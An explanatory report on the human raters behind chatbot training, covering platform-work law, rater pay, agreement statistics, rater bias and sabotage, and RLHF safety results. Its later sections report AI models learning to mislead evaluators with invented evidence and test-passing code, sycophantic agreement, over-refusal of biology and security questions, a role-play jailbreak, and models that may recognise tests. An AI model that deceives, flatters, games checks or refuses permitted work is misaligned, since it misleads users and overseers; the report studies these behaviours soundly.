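Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that only four of the 27 member states met the deadline to implement the EU directive on platform work, and that unions warn some of the others plan to weaken their existing labour laws. The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, adds that about ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Germany and Denmark were among eight countries that had not published a draft law by 1 December.

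The delay matters because a directive is an instruction to governments. Until a country passes its own law, a rater there generally can't rely on the directive in a case against a private platform. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for being late. Last year it fined Germany €34 million, a small sum for a country of that size, for missing the deadline on a directive that protects whistleblowers.

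Workers can use existing laws in the meantime. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for the delivery app Glovo were employees, and in August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems. Simet and Bacciarelli object that workers shouldn't have to win their rights "one lawsuit at a time". Using existing laws would be even harder for raters than for drivers, because many raters don't know who the client is or how to find their colleagues.

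### A treaty that covers data labelling

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers all vote, has written rules that could apply worldwide. On 12 June 2026, its annual conference adopted Convention 193 on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the convention covers online work, including data labelling and content moderation, as well as taxi rides and deliveries.

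The convention gives every platform worker the right to organise, to bargain collectively and to have a safe and healthy workplace, whether or not they count as an employee. Freelance raters in the United States don't have the first two rights under federal labour law. The convention gives only employees the right to a minimum wage and to compensation for expenses. For other workers, governments need only consider whether a minimum wage should apply. Governments must also take measures to classify workers correctly, based mainly on how people do the work and how they are paid, so the argument over who is an employee would continue under the convention.

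A worker could also ask for a written explanation of an automated decision to withhold pay or close an account, and for a review involving a person. The right seems to cover only automated decisions, so it might not help a contractor if a human reviewer accuses them of using AI and refuses to say why.

The convention binds only the countries that ratify it. The United States, where OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are based, voted against it, and the UK abstained. The conference ran out of time to finish a recommendation with more detailed guidance. The convention was written largely with drivers and couriers in mind, and without that guidance, a government that ratifies it now will have to work out how it applies to someone who rates responses at home for an unnamed client.

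### Fairwork's ratings

Companies can also improve conditions without a new law, and Fairwork rates them to encourage this. It scores each company on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, with up to two points for each. A company must earn the first point in a category to get the second. For pay, the first point requires the local minimum wage and the second requires a living wage.

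Researchers examine contracts and policies, interview managers and ask workers whether the policies are followed. They award a point only when they have clear evidence, so a low score can mean that a company treats workers badly or that it didn't cooperate. Companies see their provisional scores and can submit more evidence.

Alyanak and colleagues applied this method to Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian company that gives data work to refugees and people in war zones. It has about 125 active workers in a typical quarter, mostly in Syria, and hires many through partner organisations. The workers mostly label images or monitor live systems rather than review chatbot responses. But the company shares with Google and OpenAI, on a smaller scale, the problem of setting standards for people whom someone else pays.

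The company promised at least €4 an hour when the research began in 2024. One worker said that about a quarter of the pay disappeared in transaction fees and similar charges. The company's own first audit found losses of up to 40% in some places. It made 14 changes during the assessment, including these:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Bank, currency and other charges reduced pay | Partners may deduct no more than 10% for these charges, and get a separate fee worth 20% of the project |
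| The company didn't know what workers received | It asks at least 10% of workers each quarter |
| The minimum rate was €4 an hour | It rose to €5, above the living wage in every country where the company operates |
| Workers might not know the safety policy | Partners must give them the policy, and they must receive training in it |

A worker on the old minimum rate could have kept as little as €2.40 an hour. Under the new rules, the same worker should keep at least €4.50. The company received both points for pay but only one for conditions, because its freelancers have no paid sick leave. A health fund can pay up to €1,533 towards treatment, but the money goes to whoever applies first. The company scored six out of ten overall.

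The evidence from workers was thin, with 19 survey responses and six interviews, and the researchers couldn't reach people at every partner. Humans in the Loop had also agreed to the assessment and helped with it. A company that doesn't care about its score can ignore Fairwork. The changes are still a useful example, because the company asked its workers how much money they were losing and found out. OpenAI and Google could ask their vendors' raters the same question at very little cost.

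### Would stricter rules cost raters their jobs?

Employers' representatives at the International Labour Organization argued for looser, more flexible rules. A common argument for this is that online work moves easily, so a country that makes raters more expensive may lose the work to another country. Some evidence supports this. For one project, Mercor avoided recruiting in places where its pay was below the legal minimum, and some Sama workers lost their jobs when the company stopped labelling harmful text.

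AWU-CWA and TechEquity reply that the industry is already "driving a race to the bottom" in rich and poor countries alike, so weak rules don't protect anyone for long. The argument that jobs will move is much stronger against a rule in one state than against a minimum standard that applies everywhere, which the convention is meant to set. The argument is also weaker for specialists, because a developer that wants an American lawyer's opinion on a response about American law can't easily buy it somewhere cheaper.

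Wages may also be too small a part of the price to decide where the work goes. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for labellers, most of whom took home no more than $1.44 an hour. Doubling that pay would have raised the price by about 12%, ignoring taxes, even if Sama had passed on the whole increase. OpenAI would probably not have abandoned the project over that difference, though a vendor competing for a much larger contract might worry about it.

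These low-paid jobs may not last, either. In the survey of US data workers, 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52% believed they were training it to replace someone else's.

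## How far can the ratings be trusted?

Two raters who see the same pair of responses often choose differently. The raters who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other about as often, so the InstructGPT raters were probably not unusually careless.

An agreement rate of 73% is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who chose by tossing coins would agree half the time. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

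κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time, so if chance agreement is 50%, their kappa is (0.726 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.45. They could also mark ties, so chance agreement may have been a little lower.

Very different groups of raters could produce an agreement rate of about 73%. Perhaps they all agreed on 45% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, in which case adding raters would only add guesses on the difficult pairs. Or perhaps each rater independently picked the more popular response 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), in which case a majority of three raters would pick it 93% of the time.

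Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor. Agreement may be low partly because a single question covers too much. If one response is helpful but risky and the other is safe but useless, a rater has to decide which quality matters more. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared asking crowdworkers for one overall preference with asking them to judge helpfulness and safety separately, and found higher agreement on the separate questions.

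| Who agreed, and on what | Agreement | Kappa, if chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training raters, overall ranking | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | About 63% | 0.26 |
| *Safe RLHF*, overall preference | 61.65% | 0.23 |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety only | 66.53% | 0.33 |

For the safety dataset in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people rated how harmful prompts were on a four-point scale. Agreement between them, measured by kappa, was 0.55 after researchers reduced the ratings to two categories. Some disagreement was inevitable because the researchers had chosen prompts that a strong content filter had misclassified. Kappa was also 0.55 when Anthropic had three people judge whether red teamers' attacks had succeeded, on a yes-or-no version of the question.

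Labels can be useful even when raters often disagree. *Paved with True Intents* retrained a filter on its own raters' labels in place of a dataset's original labels for the same prompts. The filter's average F1 score on new data rose slightly, from 0.800 to 0.811, so the new labels were evidently no worse than the old ones.

### How developers check their raters

OpenAI tested InstructGPT's raters before hiring them. According to Coyne, it generally rejected applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Applicants also had to flag sensitive text and write responses to sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored those responses.

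OpenAI later hired a second group of raters without this screening test, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the first group. Screening therefore doesn't seem to have made the raters more consistent. It may still have found people who were better at noticing harmful text, which was one of its aims.

A rater who passes a test may stop trying afterwards, so a developer can hide questions it has already answered among the ordinary tasks. Suppose there are 20 hidden questions with two options each, and the pass mark is 15. A rater who guesses at random has about a 2% chance of passing. A careful rater who gives the developer's answer 84% of the time has about a 9% chance of failing, so a developer that dismissed people after one bad result would lose some good raters. Hidden questions also measure agreement with the developer, so a rater who is right when the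 developer is wrong loses a mark.

Bai and colleagues checked how well raters wrote rather than how often they agreed, because they thought that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its responses well. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking. But about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data, so an odd preference in one of them would have affected the data much more than it would in a large crowd.

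Some vendors have a second person rate the same response. At GlobalLogic, raters who disagreed had to hold a "consensus meeting", according to Bansal's Guardian article, which Antonio Casilli reposted as *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. One worker said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli told Bansal that working together can improve accuracy, but that people with more motivation or "stronger cultural capital" may sway the group.

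A meeting between two raters who disagree is useful if one has missed a line in the guidelines or found a source the other has not seen. It is much less useful if both have understood the response and still disagree. Agreement measured after the meeting would be close to 100%, whichever rater was right, so a vendor that wants to know how reliable its ratings are should keep the raters' original ratings and measure agreement on those.

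### Mistakes, shared bias, AI use and sabotage

Some bad ratings come from people who don't have the time or knowledge to do better. Raters at GlobalLogic worked under time limits, couldn't skip unfamiliar prompts, and had to cover a wide range of subjects. One told Bansal he had recently had to check the accuracy of responses on astrophysics and mathematics, although he had "no knowledge" of either.

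If some raters guess at random, they weaken the result but don't reverse it. Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer a safe response to a harmful one. If one rating in ten is a coin toss, the recorded preference falls to 77%. The reward model would still learn to score the safe response higher, but by a smaller margin.

Lack of knowledge does more damage when it leads raters to the same wrong answer. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, even though Bai and colleagues had told them that "lying isn't helpful". The researchers had not expected them to do much fact-checking. Clicking a link takes seconds, but a hurried rater may skip it and choose the response with links because it looks better researched.

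The resulting reward model may have learned something similar. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it scored the better response higher 86% of the time. But in each of its three most confident mistakes, it scored a thorough, sophisticated-sounding response with misleading information above one that admitted ignorance.

An agreement rate can't reveal a bias that raters share. If two raters both believe an invented reference is real, they agree perfectly. To find the error, a developer needs outside evidence, such as a specialist's opinion or a check of the source.

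When raters secretly use AI, the developer gets a model's judgement instead of the human judgement it paid for. One of the contractors who told Cox about the dismissals on OpenAI's projects called AI use "the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP" and said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. This is one person's impression, and the number of dismissals is unknown.

OpenAI's projects rely on other contractors to catch AI use. An internal document bans these reviewers from using GPTZero or any other AI detector because "they are not reliable". It also bans them from using AI in their own work, including Grammarly and AI translation. They are supposed to judge the overall pattern rather than one clue. In Slack channels where reviewers ask for advice, many post an example and ask whether it is AI. A contractor said the answer is usually yes, but nobody in the channel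 can confirm it. Reviewers also probably post only suspicious examples, so the answers don't show how common AI use is.

This method works better for written criticism than for a bare choice between two responses. Written criticism may contain signs of AI use, such as odd phrases or too many dashes. A choice looks the same whether a person or an AI made it, so a reviewer would have little to go on except how quickly the rater answered. One dismissed contractor, who admitted using AI, told Cox, "I just needed a little boost".

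Comparing raters with each other might not help either, because AI use could increase agreement. Two raters who paste the same question into the same chatbot may look unusually reliable. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, cite earlier findings that AI models disagree less than people on safety tasks. In their own test, pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the examples.

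A few raters give bad ratings on purpose. One contractor who has trained models for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response to sabotage the training, and sometimes picked at random. Cox doesn't say which companies' models were affected. The contractor wasn't sure the bad ratings made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

That doubt seems reasonable for a large project. Deliberately reversing a rating lowers the measured preference twice as much as choosing at random, so if one rating in ten were reversed, an 80% preference would fall to 74%. But if one of 300 equally active raters reversed every choice, it would fall only to 79.8%. In a group like Anthropic's, where about 20 people produced most of the data, a typical member of those 20 would contribute 4% of it and could reduce the preference to 77.6%. Hidden questions should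 catch someone who always picks the worse response, but someone who does so only occasionally could easily pass.

### When disagreement is worth keeping

Raters can disagree without making a mistake. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish raters who misunderstand the task from those who interpret a vague rule differently and those who hold different values. A developer can fix the first problem with better training and the second with clearer rules, but neither will settle a dispute between raters who understand a rule and disagree about whether it is right.

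Oesterling and colleagues looked for all three in DICES-350, an older dataset of 350 chatbot conversations in which people tried to provoke the model. The same 123 raters judged the safety of every conversation, giving 43,050 overall ratings, and safety experts provided their own labels. The researchers then analysed the ratings in three steps:

1. An AI model recorded which features each conversation had, such as a false factual claim or a chatbot that changed the subject.
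2. For each rater, software learned simple rules that predicted when they would call a response unsafe, such as "unsafe if both of these features are present".
3. The researchers compared these rules with ones learned from the experts' labels.

Some raters misunderstood the task, which was to judge only the chatbot's response, and marked safe responses as unsafe because the user had said something harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had marked these responses as safe, but the raters' objections were reasonable because the instructions didn't say whether changing the subject was enough.

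The researchers also found that safety judgments differed by age and education. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education judged this unsafe, perhaps because they saw it as medical advice, while those with a high-school education or less judged it safe.

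These examples show that groups can differ, but not how large the differences are in the general population. The rules are also approximations. In an earlier test on a different dataset, rules of this kind reproduced 71–83% of AI models' labels. Oesterling and colleagues warn against assuming that age or education causes the differences, or using them to predict what an individual will think.

Most developers settle disagreements between raters by majority vote, so the final label doesn't show how many raters disagreed. If 62 of the 123 raters call a response safe and 61 call it unsafe, the label is the same as if all 123 had called it safe. The researchers found that most of the groups had rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the majority did not. A model trained on the majority's labels would get no information about those objections.

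Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's. This would preserve objections that a vote would erase, but the rules can make a response count only as unsafe, not as safe. Each added group could therefore make the model more cautious, including about topics that other groups want to discuss.

### Differences between places

The right judgement can also depend on where the user lives. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Each prompt combines a short text with an image, and both are harmless on their own. For example, a user asks, "Should I gift this?" and attaches a picture of a clock. In Chinese-speaking cultures, giving someone a clock is taboo because the phrase for it sounds almost the same as the one for attending a funeral.

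Local teams wrote the prompts, and three bilingual raters from the same place judged each response in a sample. They first decided whether it encouraged physical danger, illegal acts or other material harm under local conditions, and then, separately, whether it was culturally appropriate. Recommending the clock would pass on safety but fail on appropriateness. Telling a traveller to pack an e-cigarette for Singapore would fail on safety, because bringing one in is illegal there.

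Parrish and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Place | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh and Singapore | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| India, Pakistan and Taiwan | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Korea, prompts in English | Above 0.9 |
| Korea, prompts in Korean | About 0.5 |

The places had different prompts and different procedures for settling disagreements, so Parrish and colleagues advise caution about comparing them. The ratings therefore don't establish that Singaporeans share clearer norms than Indians do. In Korea, a vendor recruited the raters for the English prompts, while nine of the paper's own authors, mostly graduate students, rated the Korean ones, so either the language or the people could explain the gap between the two groups.

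*Pluralis* can't show whether people in different countries would disagree about the same response, because raters judged only responses to prompts from their own place. It does show that using local raters doesn't guarantee a single local answer. The raters were few and not very varied. India had four for each language, and all the Hindi and Tamil raters were Hindu. Singapore had Malay and Tamil speakers but no group from its Chinese population.

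### Who trained the 2022 models?

These differences make it important to know who the raters are, but developers now publish very little about them. For *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Chalkidis searched public documents on six model families for details of how developers choose and train raters. The most informative documents were from 2022.

| | OpenAI's InstructGPT raters | Anthropic's crowdworkers |
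|---|---|---|
| Location | 53% South-East Asia, 17% United States | All in the United States |
| Age | 75% under 35 | About 80% aged 45 or under |
| Education | 90% with a degree | More than 70% with a degree |
| Gender | About half men and half women, 5% non-binary or other | About half men and half women |
| Other details | About 40 people | 68% white, 10% LGBTQ+ |

Anthropic's red teamers, whom it surveyed separately, were similarly unrepresentative. Of the 115 who answered, 94 identified as white and one as Hispanic. None were under 25, and about two-thirds had at least a college degree, compared with a third of the US population.

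Even these figures describe the workers rather than the ratings. About 20 people produced most of the data for Anthropic's assistant, so a survey that counts every worker equally is a poor guide to whose preferences the model learned. A developer could fix this by limiting how much data each person contributes, but it would then have to recruit and train more people.

Chalkidis found no further information about how OpenAI chose its raters for GPT-4 and later models. Anthropic said it used several data work platforms, and Google said it considered diversity in gender, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data projects. This is too little to tell whether raters in 2026 are more representative than those in 2022.

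### Could distress bias the ratings?

Most of the differences described so far depend on who the raters are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the same person may also choose differently after weeks of stressful or distressing work. They expect raters under strain to prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional approval over ones that soon move on to practical advice. In the dementia example, a tired and upset rater might choose the response that calls the user a wonderful child over the one that explains what to say to the father.

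This could happen if raters move between labelling harmful text and comparing ordinary responses. It could also happen during comparison work alone, since some users write about suicide, abuse or violence.

Averaging many ratings would not remove a shift that the strained raters shared. Suppose raters normally choose a response with probability p, and a fraction f of the ratings come from people under strain, who choose it with probability p + δ. The average is then:

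(1 − f) × p + f × (p + δ) = p + fδ

The number of raters doesn't appear in this formula, so hiring more of them under the same conditions doesn't reduce the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which 20% of ratings come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the sympathetic response. A preference of 50% then becomes 53%. Increasing the number of independent ratings from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the typical random error from about 1.6 points to 0.16, but the shift remains three points.

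Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average less certain but doesn't make the shift larger.

Training could then amplify the shift. A reward model that learns a 53% preference instead of an even split would score the sympathetic response about 0.12 points higher than the other. With β = 0.1, perfect reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of the sympathetic response by about 3.3. If the chatbot gave the two responses equally often before training, it would give the sympathetic one 77% of the time afterwards.

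So far, it is only a hypothesis that distress shifts raters' choices. The mathematics shows what would follow if it did, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the numbers as illustrations, and nobody has measured f, δ or the correlation for people who compare chatbot responses.

One proposal is to test whether finished models give unusually approving responses to distressed users but not to people with neutral questions. This pattern would be weak evidence that distressing material affects raters' choices, because a company might have made its chatbot sympathetic on purpose, or the raters might have favoured flattery for other reasons. A better test would be to follow the same raters over time and see whether their choices change as they read more distressing material, after allowing for changes in the prompts, the model and the guidelines. Outsiders can't do this without data that only developers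 and vendors have.

### Whose judgement should count?

Whether disagreement among raters is a fault also depends on what the developer wants from them. Coyne describes three roles. Raters can stand in for the developer (extension), provide information about facts or public opinion (evidence), or represent the public with some right to overrule the developer (authority).

| Role | Whom to hire | How to check the ratings | How to settle disagreement |
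|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for the developer | People who judge as the developer would | Compare them with the developer's answers | Take a majority vote; the developer can overrule it |
| Witness to a fact | People who know the subject | See whether they agree with each other | A majority vote is usually enough |
| Witness to public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know what the public thinks | Don't require agreement with the developer or each other | Record what percentage holds each view |
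| Representative of the public | A random, representative group | Don't require agreement with the developer or each other | Use a fair procedure, such as a majority vote, possibly with protection for minorities |

OpenAI used InstructGPT's raters mainly as stand-ins for its researchers, who wrote that they were training the model on their own preferences. It therefore made sense to reject applicants who disagreed with them. Screening for agreement would ruin a survey of public opinion, because it would remove the people whose views the developer had not anticipated. GlobalLogic's consensus meetings would damage such a survey in a similar way, since a rater who gives in to a colleague no longer reports an independent opinion.

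Coyne classes Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers as witnesses because the researchers let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. His example of the third role is jury learning, a method in which a developer chooses which groups should decide a label, and in what proportions.

Many instructions don't make clear whose standard raters should use. OpenAI told raters to make sure responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but a rater could apply the company's idea of harm, their own or the public's. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why raters so often disagree. A developer could test this by giving two groups the same responses and telling only one group whose standard to use.

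The roles also affect who is responsible when a chatbot causes harm. A company might select people who agree with its own staff, then say that representatives of the public approved a kind of response. It would appear to share the responsibility while keeping nearly all the control. The raters described in earlier sections would also make poor representatives, because they are not a random sample of the public and many can lose their work if a reviewer dislikes their answers.

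Coyne thinks the raters' role should depend on the question. A company can reasonably decide whether its chatbot should sound excited or neutral, so raters can stand in for it. The correct dose of a drug is a matter of fact, so the developer should ask people who know about medicine. People may disagree about whether a song lyric is offensive, and the answer depends on what they think, so the developer should keep the percentage of raters who find it offensive. For political disputes, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election, Coyne favours giving a representative group the authority to decide. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks the public should have a say in whether the chatbot takes a stance or refuses to answer.

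Splitting up the questions in this way gives the developer several sets of ratings to combine. A response might have a tone the public likes but contain a mistake only a nurse would notice. Coyne leaves open how much each judgement should count, and suggests asking whether the developer, experts or the public should decide that too. A developer that trains on a single score has already weighted the judgements, perhaps unintentionally.

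## Does human review make chatbots safer?

Raters often disagree, but their choices can still improve a model because training averages over thousands of them. The improvements depend on what the raters reward. In early experiments, human review made chatbots much more helpful and less likely to invent facts, but it reduced abusive text only under some conditions. It can also teach a chatbot to tell people what they want to hear.

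### What improved in InstructGPT

InstructGPT and GPT-3 had the same architecture and differed only in the training on raters' work, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of that training. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Their other main results were:

| Measure | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
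|---|---|
| Raters' preference, largest models | Won 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples |
| Invented facts in tasks such as summarising | 21%, against 41% |
| Truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA | About twice as many |
| Toxic text when told to be respectful | About 25% less |
| Toxic text without that instruction | About the same |
| Toxic text when told to be toxic | Much more |
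| Social bias | No improvement |

Careful prompting could have achieved some of the gain in preference, since worked examples alone made GPT-3 more competitive. The gain in truthfulness did not extend to the smallest InstructGPT model, which did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

For the toxicity tests, the models continued passages from a public collection, some of them already abusive. Raters and Google's Perspective classifier scored the continuations. InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3, including instructions to be abusive. This partly reflects OpenAI's choice to put helpfulness first during training, so the result doesn't show how much safer the same raters could have made the model with different guidelines.

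The model that OpenAI had trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic of the models, but raters liked its continuations least. Ouyang and colleagues thought it might be writing very short or broken text, which would be unlikely to offend anyone.

OpenAI's researchers measured bias using pairs of sentences that differ in whether they express a stereotype. An unbiased model should assign both sentences the same probability. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3, and did worse when told to be respectful. It seemed to become more certain of its choices whether or not they were stereotypes, so the test may have measured confidence as well as bias.

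Training also gave InstructGPT some unwanted habits. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility. It also offered several theories about the benefits of eating socks after meditating when asked why this was important. The researchers attributed this to a lack of training prompts with false premises.

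These results come from one company's customers, who wrote almost entirely in English, and from a small team of raters. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most of the comparisons.

### Which models were hardest to provoke?

Anthropic's red-teaming study tested safety more directly. Ganguli and colleagues randomly assigned each red teamer one of four types of model, without telling them which. Each type came in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

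| Type of model | How Anthropic made it | How hard it was to provoke |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Base model with one sample conversation in its prompt | No clear change with size |
| Prompted | Base model with 14 samples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour | About the same as the plain model |
| Rejection sampling | Prompted model, with a reward model picking the least harmful of 16 responses | Hardest at every size, but often evasive |
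| RLHF | Prompted model, trained to raise the reward model's scores | Harder as size increased, and level with rejection sampling at 52 billion |

The last column relies on harmlessness scores from the same reward model that Anthropic used to build the two safer types. Anthropic trained the RLHF models to raise those scores, so their good results are partly a product of that training. The red teamers' ratings of their own success don't depend on the reward model. Those ratings also showed that rejection sampling made a model much harder to provoke, but they showed no clear trend with size for any type, including RLHF.

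Raters' judgements did help, at least through rejection sampling. But the rejection sampling model was often harmless because it avoided the question, which wouldn't help the person asking much. Both safer types still produced some very harmful responses, despite better average scores.

The crowdworkers missed some attacks. Anthropic's staff found that the RLHF model would write offensive text if asked to play a malevolent character, for instance by entering "4chan mode", after the notoriously abusive message board. The attacks that Anthropic released include none of this kind, and none that asked for harmful computer code, although the models had learnt some Python. Crowdworkers may also have been unable to judge some of the attacks they did try, such as asking how to make a drug.

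### Refusals in current models

Current chatbots refuse most plainly harmful requests in their developers' tests and rarely refuse harmless ones. Developers usually report both rates, because a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score for safety. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful prompts and had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model.

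*Section 8*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives exact figures for some slightly older models.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |

In 10,000 harmful requests, Mythos Preview would give about 216 harmful responses and Opus 4.6 about 73. In 10,000 harmless requests, Mythos Preview would needlessly refuse about six and Opus 4.6 about 71. Almost all the difference in harmful responses came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, a new category in the test. Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of these and Opus 4.6 on fewer than 5%. A model can therefore average close to 98% safe responses and still have a serious weakness in one subject.

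OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, improved on both measures, handling unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. The test prompts came from real use and from human red teamers. OpenAI separately tested attempts to get around the models' refusals and obtain forbidden help with hacking. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of these requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI warns in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model will be reliable elsewhere, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

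The rate of needless refusal also depends on whether the test includes the content filters. Anthropic reported very low rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI. It refused about 35% of the tasks in another test, which gave AI agents long tasks. Most of the difference probably comes from Fable 5's filters, which blocked almost all biology at launch.

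None of these rates measures the effect of human ratings alone. Developers don't publish results for the same model trained without those ratings, a comparison Ouyang and colleagues made in effect by testing InstructGPT against GPT-3. Developers also combine human ratings with other methods. As early as 2023, Anthropic trained Claude 2's reward model on people's judgements of helpfulness but on an AI's judgements of harmlessness. OpenAI attributes Astra's better refusals to new training techniques.

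Some improvements don't involve training. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. Anthropic largely fixed this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the chatbot before each conversation. A test of the finished product would include that improvement, even though it didn't come from training the model on raters' choices.

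### More convincing, but no more correct

The main weakness of training on human judgements is that raters approve of what looks right to them. If they can't spot a mistake, the chatbot can raise its score by making the mistake more convincing.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human reviewers on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the question-answering models to get higher scores from a reward model, and the programming models to pass two simple tests like those people tended to write. They then asked 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering to judge the arguments, and ten students who knew Python to judge the programs, from both before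 and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became barely more accurate. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators misjudged a choice between two answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors, since evaluators earned more for correct judgements and used the full three minutes on each question both before and after training.

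The trained models made up more believable evidence, including statistics, and kept their arguments consistent. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. Trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator tried.

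When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models gave correct answers more often and misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

The models had only seven billion parameters. Evaluators had three minutes per question or ten per program, and might have caught more mistakes with more time. But raters on Google's Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes, so the time limit makes the experiment more relevant to commercial rating.

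### When agreement wins

A chatbot can flatter or agree with a user more easily than it can produce a convincing false proof. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised an argument more if the user said they liked it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

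To find out whether raters encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe the pairs of responses in 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. They fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed the chance of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

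In another test, crowdworkers chose between two responses to users who held one of 266 misconceptions. One response agreed convincingly with the user, and the other corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Sharma and colleagues had selected each agreeing response from 4,096 attempts, so it was probably much more persuasive than an ordinary one. The crowdworkers also couldn't look anything up.

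Claude 2's reward model had a similar weakness. It scored the sycophantic response higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions it still favored the sycophantic response 45% of the time. Training a chatbot on these scores would therefore encourage it to explain its corrections, but would sometimes still reward it for agreeing with a misconception.

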